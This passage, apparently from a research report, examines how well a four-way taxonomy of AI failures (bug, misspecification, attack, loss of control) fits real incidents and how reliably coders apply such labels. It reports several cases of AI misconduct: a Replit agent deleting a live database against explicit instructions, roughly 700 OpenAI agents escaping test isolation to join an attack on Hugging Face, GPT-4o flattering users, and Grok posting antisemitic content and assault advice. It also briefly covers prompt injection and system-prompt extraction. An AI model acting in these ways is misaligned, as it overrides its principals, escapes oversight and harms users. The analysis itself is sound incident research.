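The true number of straddling incidents among the 78 could also lie outside the range of 9 to 18, because these labels don't map one-to-one onto the four-way split. An incident labelled both "specification" and "robustness" might have had a wrong requirement and a false assumption, which are both validity failures in the four-way split, so it would have one category instead of two. An incident labelled only "robustness" could have two categories instead of one if an attacker exploited a false assumption.

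### Harm that fits none of the four categories

CSET's three labels describe what went wrong in or around an AI system, so they do not suit cases where the system worked and somebody used it to do harm. Hoffmann, also at CSET, later derived a broader set of six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, then checked them on a random sample of 200. The random sample was an improvement because CSET had not chosen the earlier incidents at random and the database had since grown by more than half.

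| Mechanism | Meaning | Closest part of the four-way split |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system for a harmful purpose | None |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system that its developer did not intend for that purpose | None |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack makes the system do harm or fail to act | Attack |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions, degrades or is biased | Bug or misspecification |
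| Failures of human oversight | A person supervising the system fails to catch or overrule its mistakes | Loss of control, in some cases |
| Integration harm | A working system has unintended consequences where it is deployed | Arguably misspecification |

AI failures include both bugs and misspecifications. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. If the state had required the algorithm to account for these conditions correctly, the error was a bug. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. This disparity looks more like a misspecification, unless the program's makers had required equal error rates.

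Failures of human oversight fit the control category only when people had no real chance to intervene. Hoffmann describes crashes that clearly fit, in which a car's driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. By contrast, a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had cheated on an English test required for British visas, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers had to agree before a result became invalid, but they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. They apparently had the authority to overrule the software and did not use it enough, so this was not a loss of control in the 2015 sense.

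Integration harm is the hardest mechanism to place. In one example, Starbucks used an algorithm to schedule shifts according to predicted customer numbers. Workers got irregular hours at short notice, which made it hard to plan their lives or rely on their income. It seems reasonable to call this a misspecification, because the requirements covered the company's costs but omitted the workers' need for predictable hours.

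ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, is harder to classify. After Chicago's police adopted it in 2016, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, and officers responded more slowly to emergency calls. A coder could blame a false assumption that the city had enough officers, but that assumption was part of the police department's plans, and ShotSpotter's makers may never have stated it. If every poor decision to buy a working system counts as a validity failure, the category also covers many ordinary mistakes in public administration.

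Harm by design fits none of the four categories. Apps that turn photographs of women into fake nude images do what their developers intended, nobody has attacked them, and their owners can switch them off at any time. Russell and colleagues' account of wrong requirements concerns systems that disappoint their makers. The makers of these apps got what they wanted, so revising the specification to match their intentions would change nothing. One could still argue that the requirements were wrong in another sense, because the result is unacceptable to the women in the photographs.

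Misuse is similar, except that the user intends the harm. In 2023, for example, people on the forum 4chan used voice software from ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. The software produced a convincing voice, as it was meant to. A coder could call this a misspecification only with evidence that the company had relied on its customers to behave well. Misuse can also be hard to distinguish from an attack, since some users have to trick a model before it will help them.

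Hoffmann attributes 89 of the 200 incidents (45%) at least partly to AI failures. In another 48 (24%, with a margin of error of about six points), she could tell that someone had used AI to do harm, but not whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built for that purpose. This uncertainty doesn't matter for the four-way split, which has no category for either. The 48 incidents exclude cases she could identify as misuse or harm by design.

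Some of the 48 may have a second mechanism that fits the split. As Hoffmann notes, people often attack a model's safeguards to misuse it, and systems built to do harm can also malfunction. A direct test might require 95% of incidents to fit at least one category, which would allow only 10 exceptions in 200. To pass, at least 38 of these 48 incidents would need a second mechanism that fits, and every other incident in the sample would have to fit too, which seems unlikely.

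Another classification of the same database gives a similar result. The MIT AI Risk Repository categorizes risks by who caused the harm, whether it was intentional and what kind of risk it involved. Simon Mylius used an automated process to apply these categories to 988 incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the totals. The largest risk domain is malicious actors and misuse, with 283 incidents (29%), followed by system failures and limitations with 261, and discrimination and toxicity with 219.

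For intent, 560 incidents are labelled unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other. "Intentional" means that the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing some goal, so 416 is not a count of misuse. The label can also apply to a company that deliberately programs a system to deceive. For main cause, 281 incidents are labelled human, 699 AI and 8 other. At least 127 of the intentional incidents must have AI as their main cause, because only 289 incidents have a human or other cause.

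Most of the 416 intentional incidents are probably not attacks on AI systems either. MIT's scheme puts such attacks in the privacy and security domain, which has only 76 incidents, so at least 340 of the 416 are in other domains. If the automated process followed the definitions, attacks make up at most 8% of all 988 incidents, and the share may be lower because some of the 76 may be leaks without an attacker.

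The same data contain little sign of loss of control in the newer, stronger sense of a system escaping human control. Of the 261 incidents in the domain for system failures, 253 involve systems that lacked capability or robustness. The other eight fall under the domain's remaining categories, which include AI systems pursuing their own goals against people's wishes. But the data cover only 988 incidents, about two-thirds of those in the database by June 2026, and newer events may look different. In July 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

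Paeth and colleagues found the same gap in coverage when they used a taxonomy of technical causes. The taxonomy did not apply to some incidents because no technical failing had led to the harm. These included deepfakes and harms spread across a whole society, such as a recommendation algorithm that allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. A coder could classify the recommendation algorithm as a misspecification if it served engagement in a way that harmed the public, but the deepfakes would still not fit any of the four categories.

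The four-way split covers attacks on AI systems and most accidents, but not deliberate harm done with systems that work. Such harm probably accounts for about a quarter of incidents in the AI Incident Database. The share would be smaller in the Agent Incident Registry, which leaves out deepfakes.

### Incidents with several causes

Paeth and colleagues discuss the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. For its pilot, Pittaras and McGregor had researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise annotate 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database, about 12% of the total at the time. The annotators recorded what each system was for, how it worked and which technical causes might explain its failure. They found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident.

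Judging by that figure, almost every incident has several causes, but these causes are much more specific than the four categories, so several can fall within one category. Suppose a face-recognition system learns from too few photographs of dark-skinned people and then misidentifies a dark-skinned man. An annotator could list a limited dataset, distributional bias and a failure to generalise. In the four-way split, all three could describe one misspecification, the false assumption that the system's training photographs resembled the people it would be used on.

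The average also includes causes that the annotators only suspected. They marked each annotation as "known" or "potential", and 51% were potential. This percentage covers the systems' goals and methods as well as the causes of failure. Goals are usually easy to identify, and if all the goal annotations were known, about 61% of the rest were potential. An annotator who cannot tell which of three causes was responsible may list all three, so an incident with one cause may appear to have three.

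Later annotations show which causes experts feel able to identify from public sources. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known cause is a failure to generalise, with 68 incidents, followed by unsafe exposure or access with 47 and lack of transparency with 42. The most common potential cause is a limited dataset, with 26. Experts probably have to guess about the dataset more often because outsiders can see that a system failed in a new situation but rarely know what data it learned from.

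None of the three most common known causes fits just one of the four categories. A failure to generalise is usually a misspecification, but it can be a bug if the developer had promised a certain accuracy in the situation where the system failed. Unsafe access may let in an attacker or let an ordinary user see something private. Lack of transparency can contribute to a loss of control by preventing people from noticing a problem in time to stop it, but it doesn't always do so.

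Multiple labels are also common in the Agent Incident Registry. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 of its records with a list of ten security risks for AI agents, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. They gave 350 of these records, or 78%, more than one of the ten codes. But an attack that receives several codes could still fit a single category in the four-way split. For example, an email with hidden instructions might take over an agent's goal, cause it to misuse a tool and exploit its access to private files. These are three of OWASP's risks, but the four-way split could count them as one security failure.

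In 113 of the registry's records, the agent's role was debatable. A coder might classify such a record as an attack if the AI was the target, or as a bug or misspecification if the agent acted by itself. This uncertainty may make the record seem to fit two categories even though only one describes what happened.

Schemes that allow only one label per incident have the opposite fault of hiding real overlap. Wang and colleagues assigned one root cause to each of their 199 incidents. When a report named several causes, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision, so their results cannot show any overlap.

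One of their incidents shows how such a rule can leave out a cause. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, so the agent broke an explicit requirement, which looks like a bug. The agent also did its development work on the live site's database, which suggests that somebody had wrongly assumed the work could not affect real data. Fixing either problem might have prevented the deletion.

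Some labels combine categories. Wang and colleagues attribute 21 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm to "unchecked authority". The term covers actions with serious consequences that would have required confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions in a process run by people. Giving an agent too much authority is a misspecification. If the missing confirmation was the only chance to stop the agent in time, the incident was a loss of control as well. The published label doesn't show how many of the 21 were both.

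CSET's early classification therefore remains the best available basis for a number, because its labels are nearly as broad as the four categories and it allowed more than one per incident. Under the assumptions above, 77% to 88% of the incidents with a known cause had a single label. A direct test of whether the categories are mutually exclusive might require 90%. The top of the range is too close to that threshold, and the labels match the categories too loosely, to conclude that the four-way split would fail such a test. The figures do suggest that a coder who had to choose one category would often, perhaps for one incident in six, have to leave out something that contributed to the harm.

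## Do independent coders give the same incident the same label?

When an incident has two causes but coders can record only one, two coders may choose different causes. If this happens often, the labels depend on the coder as much as on the incident. Nobody appears to have measured how often coders agree when they use the four-way split. Researchers have measured agreement for several other ways of classifying AI incidents, and it ranged from barely acceptable to perfect.

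### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of incidents to which two coders give the same label. This can be misleading, because coders who guessed would also match some of the time, especially if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each category.

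Suppose two coders each label 40% of incidents as misspecifications, 35% as bugs, 15% as attacks and 10% as losses of control. If they assigned these labels at random, both would choose "misspecification" for 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of incidents, "bug" for 12.25%, "attack" for 2.25% and "loss of control" for 1%, so chance agreement is 31.5%. If the coders agree on 70% of incidents, κ is (0.70 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.315), or about 0.56. This means they achieved a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

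Percent agreement is even more misleading for rare categories. If two coders each flag 4 of 100 incidents as control failures, and only 2 of these are the same, they agree on 96% of the incidents about whether there was a control failure. But they agree on only 2 of the 6 incidents that at least one of them flagged.

| | Second coder flags it | Second coder does not |
|---|---|---|
| First coder flags it | 2 | 2 |
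| First coder does not | 2 | 94 |

The coders agree on 96 of the 100 incidents, but 94 of those are incidents neither coder flags. Each coder flags four incidents, and they have only two of these in common. Chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92.3%, so κ is only about 0.48.

A single κ for the whole scheme can hide this problem. Suppose these coders agree on every incident except the four that only one of them flagged, and the other three categories make up 40%, 35% and 21% of their labels. Their overall κ would then be about 0.94, even though they agree on only half of the control failures.

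Krippendorff's alpha (α) is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance disagreement from all the coders' labels pooled together, while Cohen's kappa uses each coder's own label frequencies. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels, and it can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. With two coders, unordered categories and a reasonably large sample, the two statistics are usually close. In the 70% example, α would also be about 0.56.

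### Coders who work from public reports

The most relevant test comes from Jiao and colleagues, who classified 1,331 incidents involving children. Two team members independently coded a random sample of 150, and the team calculated agreement before the two discussed their answers. Agreement (α) was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the primary failure. By convention, 0.67 is roughly the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional. They also flagged incidents for a plausible worst case when reports did not confirm that the harm had fully happened, and agreement on whether to apply this flag was lower still (κ = 0.58).

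An α of 0.67 means the two coders disagreed quite a lot. They would agree by chance on about 17% of incidents, judging by how often each failure appears in the full dataset, so they must have chosen the same primary failure for roughly 73% of the 150 sampled incidents and different ones for about 40.

The coders disagreed most in two places. One was the choice between violating the norms of a context and failing to comply with rules or regulations. The researchers put Snap's chatbot in the norms category because it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Amazon, which kept children's voice recordings after parents asked it to delete them, is an example of failing to comply with rules. But a company that breaks a privacy law also violates what parents expect, so a coder could choose either category. The two categories account for 625 of the 1,331 incidents,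 or 47%, so confusion between them could affect a large part of the results.

The other difficult distinction was between improper use and malicious use. It depends on what the user intended, which may not be clear from a news story.

Experts have also disagreed about simpler-looking questions. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database, using only the reports in the database. Their agreement, measured with a weighted kappa that penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones, was 0.31 for the severity of ten types of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

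The reviewers also made three causal ratings for each incident, such as whether the harm was intentional. They later discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels, which the researchers compared with the labels from eight language models. Every model matched the consensus on causes clearly more often than the reviewers had originally matched each other, so the reviewers must have disagreed on a fair number of the 30 causal ratings. The sample is too small for precise conclusions, because a single incident can change a percentage by 10 points on the scales with one rating per incident.

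Paeth and colleagues report that the developers of CSET's later taxonomy of harms repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures. The revisions reduced variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

Coders probably agree more easily when a report states the answer directly. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classifies the actions people took to repair harm from incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. Three coders reached 93% "inter-coder reliability" on these actions in a sample of 200 incidents. If this is a plain percentage, it may make agreement look stronger than it is, because most incidents probably involved only a few of the possible actions and coders could often agree just by marking the others absent. Still, a journalist can observe an apology or a compensation payment much more easily than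 the cause of a software failure.

Research on road crashes shows that an incomplete report can cause disagreement even about a physical fact. Bhagat, Shihab and Wood (2025) studied whether Iowa police reports described crashes related to an intersection, in *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives*. They judged 23.4% of 58,566 reports to be significantly ambiguous, for example because they were very short or used a word like "near". They asked four transport experts to classify 100 reports for which at least one computer model's label differed from the official record. On ambiguous reports, the experts agreed 58% of the time.

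Agreement rose to 72% when the experts also saw the output of software that picked out phrases about location and gave "at intersection" and "near intersection" different weights. The software may have helped the experts find evidence they had missed. It may also have led them all to interpret "near" the same way, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. The percentages are more useful here than the study's kappas, because Bhagat and colleagues give a nonstandard formula for chance agreement.

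### Why engineers agree more often

Studies of engineering incidents report much higher agreement. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classified 150 failures in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) covers incidents at a cloud provider. The studies by Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu at Microsoft, and by Bajaj, also measured agreement.

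| Study | What the coders classified | Sample used for agreement | κ | How the researchers got the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | Which connection between components failed, and how | 150 incidents | 0.84 | After two rounds of reconciling differences |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Which of four parts of the service or its operation failed | 31 incidents | 0.89 | After a pilot and a revision of the rules |
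| *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* | Root cause | 40% of the incidents | 0.93 | The best result from several rounds of labelling |
| Bajaj | Which of six layers of the system failed | 20 incidents | 1.00 | Before any discussion |

These coders usually had better evidence. Ranganathan and colleagues used internal postmortems, activity logs and records from Microsoft's incident management system, and checked their data with engineers. Paul and Nandy excluded any incident without a documented root cause. In both studies, somebody close to the system had generally worked out what went wrong before the coders saw the incident, so the coders mainly had to match an existing diagnosis to a category. Someone reading a news story often has to make the diagnosis as well.

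The engineers were also answering an easier question. Their categories mostly describe where a failure happened, and the component's name often appears in a log. Paul and Nandy describe a case in which one program passed a confidence threshold of 0.85 to another program and got back 0.85000000000000001. A check that required the two numbers to be exactly equal then silently discarded 23% of the results. Coders can easily agree that the failure occurred where two components exchanged data. To apply the four-way split, they would also have to decide whether the check violated a requirement or its designers had wrongly assumed that the number would come back unchanged.

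Paul and Nandy's categories can separate incidents that the four-way split would put together. They list malicious text planted in retrieved documents under retrieval failures, and tools that gain excessive permissions under tool failures, but both could be attacks. Two coders could agree perfectly on which component failed without considering whether there was an attacker.

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers measured agreement. Paul and Nandy's 0.84 partly reflects what the coders learned from discussing their differences, whereas Jiao and colleagues calculated their figures before any discussion. The cloud study used the best of several rounds, which also tends to produce a higher figure than a typical round.

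Small samples make these agreement figures uncertain. The Microsoft team gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00 for its κ of 0.89, based on 31 incidents. About 60% of the incidents in the full dataset were failures of the software that executes the models, and about 20% were infrastructure failures. If the sample had a similar mix, one fewer match would noticeably lower κ, from about 0.89 with 29 matches to about 0.83 with 28. Bajaj's coders matched on all 20 incidents, but that result is compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 14%.

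No study has varied the evidence, the categories and the procedure one at a time, so nobody can tell how much each contributes to the gap. Evidence probably matters a lot. In a study of AI agents that Paul and Nandy cite, annotators had traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did. They classified failures into 14 types, more than the four-way split has, and reached a κ of 0.88. Having many categories therefore need not prevent agreement if the record is good enough.

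### Agreement that comes from a shared rule

High agreement shows that coders apply a scheme in the same way, but the categories may still not correspond to real differences between incidents. If two coders sorted incidents by the first letter of the company's name, their κ would be almost 1, even though the labels wouldn't describe what went wrong.

Tie-break rules can have a milder form of this effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 incidents clearly belong to one category and 20 fit two equally well. The coders agree on the 80 and choose at random between the two categories for each of the others, so they match on about 10 of the 20. With the category frequencies from the earlier example, κ is about 0.85. If the researchers introduce a rule that settles every tie, κ rises to 1.00. The 20 incidents still have two causes each, but κ no longer reflects this.

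This objection applies to the Microsoft study, because its coders chose whichever contributing factor appeared first in the incident summary. Two people reading the same summary will usually identify the same first factor, even if another factor mattered more. In the cloud study, coders settled ties by choosing the category most prominent in the incident record and the engineers' discussion. This rule requires more judgement, but the label still depends on what the engineers wrote about.

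Bajaj and the second coder agreed perfectly, even though the second coder, a machine learning engineer at Meta, had only the definitions and the incident descriptions, with no examples or tie-break rules. The engineer found four of the 20 incidents ambiguous but still chose the same labels as Bajaj. Both coders labelled only two of these four by consequence. Of the other two, they classified an error by a Waymo car as an evaluation failure because the account named a gap in testing as the cause. They classified a slowdown of Amazon's Alexa as an infrastructure failure because they considered that the primary failure.

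A single hidden rule therefore cannot explain the result. Strong cues in the descriptions might explain it. Bajaj wrote a simple program that looks for keywords in the titles and descriptions, and it reproduced 49 of the 50 labels in the full dataset. Bajaj developed the keywords using these same incidents and presents the result as a consistency check, so it doesn't show that the program would work on new incidents. But if keywords are enough to recover the labels, two human readers may have relied on the same words. The engineer had also written a paper that Bajaj cites, as Bajaj discloses, so the two may think about failures in similar ways.

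Researchers could test whether coders agree only because they share a tie-break rule by giving the same incidents to two pairs of coders, with a different rule for each pair. In the invented ferry incident, for example, both coders in one pair might choose bug, while both in the other choose loss of control. If most labels stayed the same when the rule changed, that would be much better evidence that the categories fit the incidents than agreement within a pair.

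Another useful test would be to have someone unfamiliar with the categories summarize each incident from its original documents, then have new coders label the summaries. A large fall in agreement would suggest that the first descriptions had indicated which labels to choose.

### Language models as coders

Classifying thousands of incidents by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models. The MIT tracker uses them for all its labels, so the accuracy of its totals depends partly on the models. In its pilot, several models met or exceeded the human baseline on causes, risk domain and severity without any changes to their instructions. But on risk levels under the AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the human consensus less often than expected by chance.

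The human baseline is easier to meet than it sounds, because it measures how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, while the models were compared with the consensus the reviewers reached afterwards. Suppose two reviewers agree on 6 of 10 incidents, and in discussion each persuades the other on two of the remaining four. Each reviewer's original labels then match the consensus on 8 incidents. A model that matches the consensus on 7 beats the baseline of 6 but does worse than either reviewer.

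The researchers then used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to suggest five clarifications to the instructions about the AI Act. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every scale. But the researchers developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the result may not hold for others. The MIT AI Risk Repository plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

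In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks an incident involved, but its agreement initially fell short of the researchers' target. They clarified the instructions by requiring both the task and the economic sector to match the incident. Adding a concrete condition like this is also a sensible way to improve a codebook for human coders.

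The MIT researchers ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 gave consistent classifications 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a model could make the same mistake every time.

Using several different models as coders does not ensure that the labels are reliable. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) had three models classify software changes and compared their labels with 618 human labels. The models agreed with each other at a κ of 0.84, measured with a version for three or more coders, but each agreed with the human labels at only 0.69 to 0.71. The models apparently shared many errors, though mistakes in the human labels may explain some of the gap. If the study had reported only the agreement between models, it would have looked more reliable than it was.

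The models disagreed on about one change in six, and the majority vote was right on only about half of these. Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to find cases that a person should check. Labelling errors also affected the study's conclusions. A difference between code written by people alone and code written by AI under human supervision appeared in the human labels but not in the models' labels.

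Models also confuse neighbouring categories. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope. A person then checked samples of the labels and judged 93% correct for prompt injection, but only 13% for attacks on the databases that language models search by meaning. The models had confused these incidents with poisoned data and other data integrity problems.

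Some of the confusion came from incidents that fitted two categories. Lambros and Wilson describe the boundary between prompt injection and exposure of a system's hidden instructions as "clear in the taxonomy and blurred in practice". Attackers often expose these instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many incidents involve both. When the models labelled an incident as exposure of hidden instructions, they were right only 31% of the time.

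In a separate collection of 46 incidents involving AI agents, the model-assigned labels matched only 26% of the existing labels. A model's accuracy on one database may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, although 46 incidents is a small sample.

A model cannot supply facts that a report leaves out. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a model to label Reddit posts about harm from AI, and two researchers checked a sample of 94. The model's labels were 80% to 100% correct for five of six features, but only 67% correct for the sixth, which was who was using the AI tool. The two researchers also agreed least on this feature. Many posts were too vague to give a clear answer. The same problem would affect a model asked whether a system had violated an unpublished requirement.

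### How much agreement could the four-way split achieve?

Coders who applied the four-way split to news reports would probably agree about as often as Jiao and colleagues' coders did, and less often than the engineers. Their evidence would be similar to what Jiao and colleagues' coders had, and they would also have to judge causes. Having only four categories might help by removing some distinctions that confuse coders. For example, stealing a system's hidden instructions and injecting a prompt would both count as attacks.

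But none of these studies tests whether coders can agree on what is a bug and what is a misspecification. Jiao and colleagues put 128 incidents in a category for general failures of robustness and reliability, which could include both. Their coders could agree on that label while disagreeing about whether the system had violated its requirements. The engineering studies don't test this either.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40% of incidents are misspecifications, 35% bugs, 15% attacks and 10% losses of control. If two coders agreed perfectly about attacks and losses of control but could only guess whether each remaining incident was a bug or a misspecification, they would agree on about 63% of all incidents, and κ would be about 0.45. For κ to reach 0.80, they would have to agree on about 82% of the bugs and misspecifications as well as on every attack and loss of control.

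Loss of control may be so rare that a random sample of 300 incidents would measure agreement about it very imprecisely. If each coder gave that label to 12 incidents (4%), κ for the category would be about 0.48 with 6 incidents in common and about 0.57 with 7.

Researchers could add incidents in which a control failure seems likely, just as the MIT pilot chose incidents to cover every risk domain. This would give the coders more difficult cases, but κ depends on how common a category is, so the same coders could get a different κ on a random sample from the database. The researchers should publish how many incidents both coders flagged and how many only one did, so that readers can see how much evidence κ is based on.

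## Can a bug be told apart from a misspecification?

Developers' postmortems are the best place to test whether a bug can be told apart from a misspecification, because news reports rarely contain the facts needed to do so. In 2025, three companies published unusually detailed accounts of failures: Anthropic after its Claude models gave degraded answers, OpenAI after its model GPT-4o began to flatter people, and xAI after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler.

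### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. Two of them involve tokens, the words and pieces of words from which a model builds its text.

| Fault | What should have happened | What happened |
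|---|---|---|
| Routing, from 5 August | Requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 go to its ordinary servers | Some went to servers configured for a coming feature, which would let the model read much longer texts |
| Server settings, from 25 August | Tokens that hardly ever fit get a very low probability | Some got a high one, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers |
| Token selection, from late August | The most likely tokens stay available for selection | The software sometimes dropped the most likely one |

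The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The token selection fault had a longer history. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other software then chooses among the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find these tokens. In December 2024, it added a workaround for an error that occasionally dropped a token. Its engineers removed the workaround when they rewrote the code the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates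 code into instructions for the chip. Without the workaround, the approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults. One reason, according to a passage quoted in the programmer Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It also developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

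This looks like a bug because the service broke its requirements (ψ) while the assumptions about its environment (φ) held. Anthropic requires Claude to give answers of the same quality on every type of chip, and the service failed to do this while customers were sending ordinary requests. The requirement for the approximate method was especially precise. Engineers had accepted that it might get the least likely tokens wrong, but it dropped the most likely one.

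The engineers who rewrote the token selection code wrongly assumed that the compiler, which was part of their code's environment, worked correctly. This made φ false for their code, so its failure was a misspecification. For the compiler's makers, the same event was a bug. Whoever classifies the incident therefore has to decide where the system ends before asking whether φ held. Here it makes sense to treat the whole service as the system, because Anthropic's standard applies to all of it and its customers don't deal with the parts separately.

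"Bug" alone is the better label for the incident, with the weak tests recorded as a reason the faults lasted for weeks. Claude's answers got worse because the service did not meet its specification, which makes the failure a bug. A coder who treated the test suite as a system of its own could add a validity failure, because the suite was meant to detect bad answers and apparently ran as designed without detecting them. But the suite's design does not explain why the answers got worse. Adding the second label would also turn almost every bug into a misspecification, since every bug that reaches the public has got past somebody's tests.

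### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It finished the release the next day and had noticed a problem by Sunday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

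The cause was how OpenAI trained the update. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

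Before release, the update generally scored well on standard test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares the results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

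The label seems to depend on what counts as ψ, as it did for the invented chatbot that praised a hopeless business plan. The model presumably satisfied the combined reward signal, which suggests a misspecification. But if ψ is the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, the incident looks more like a bug, because that document already discouraged sycophancy.

However, it was a bug only if φ held. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In other words, OpenAI had assumed that people's immediate approval was a good guide to what served them. ChatGPT's users are outside the system wherever one draws its boundary, so this was an assumption about the environment, and it was false. OpenAI also relied on it,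 since approval in the A/B test persuaded the company to launch. The incident therefore counts as a misspecification under either candidate for ψ.

A coder could disagree by reading φ more narrowly, as covering only the conditions in which the finished chatbot operates. Ordinary people were asking ChatGPT ordinary questions, so nothing in those conditions was unexpected, and breaking the rule against sycophancy would count as a bug. That reading is hard to defend for a trained model, because ratings from the same public shaped its behaviour. Still, two careful coders could disagree here even if they knew every relevant fact.

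Outside commentators have described the incident both as a bug and, in effect, as a misspecification. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls it "an AI personality bug", using "bug" as programmers often do, for anything that needs fixing. *M-CARE* (2026), which describes AI failures in the format of medical case reports, attributes it to a badly calibrated feedback loop and invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The case report relies on OpenAI's own public statements, so it doesn't independently confirm that the incident was a misspecification.

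### xAI's retired instructions

Users of the social network X can ask Grok questions by tagging it in a post. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that on 8 July 2025 Grok made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, named Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and embraced the name "MechaHitler". Grok also gave advice on how to break into a named man's house and assault him. xAI switched off Grok's replies that afternoon, California time.

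xAI later blamed an update to software upstream of the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that the update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and unexpectedly added "a set of deprecated instructions" to those Grok was using. These instructions stayed active for 16 hours. To find out which of them mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see what changes. They pointed to three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another required it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another asked for engaging replies in the manner of a human. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

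xAI tests each new model by itself and then again as part of the bot, including its instructions. It did not explain why this failed to prevent the incident. One possibility is that nobody ran the tests on the upstream update, because it changed neither the model nor, as far as its programmers knew, the instructions. Afterwards xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system, tested it on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong and added further checks before release.

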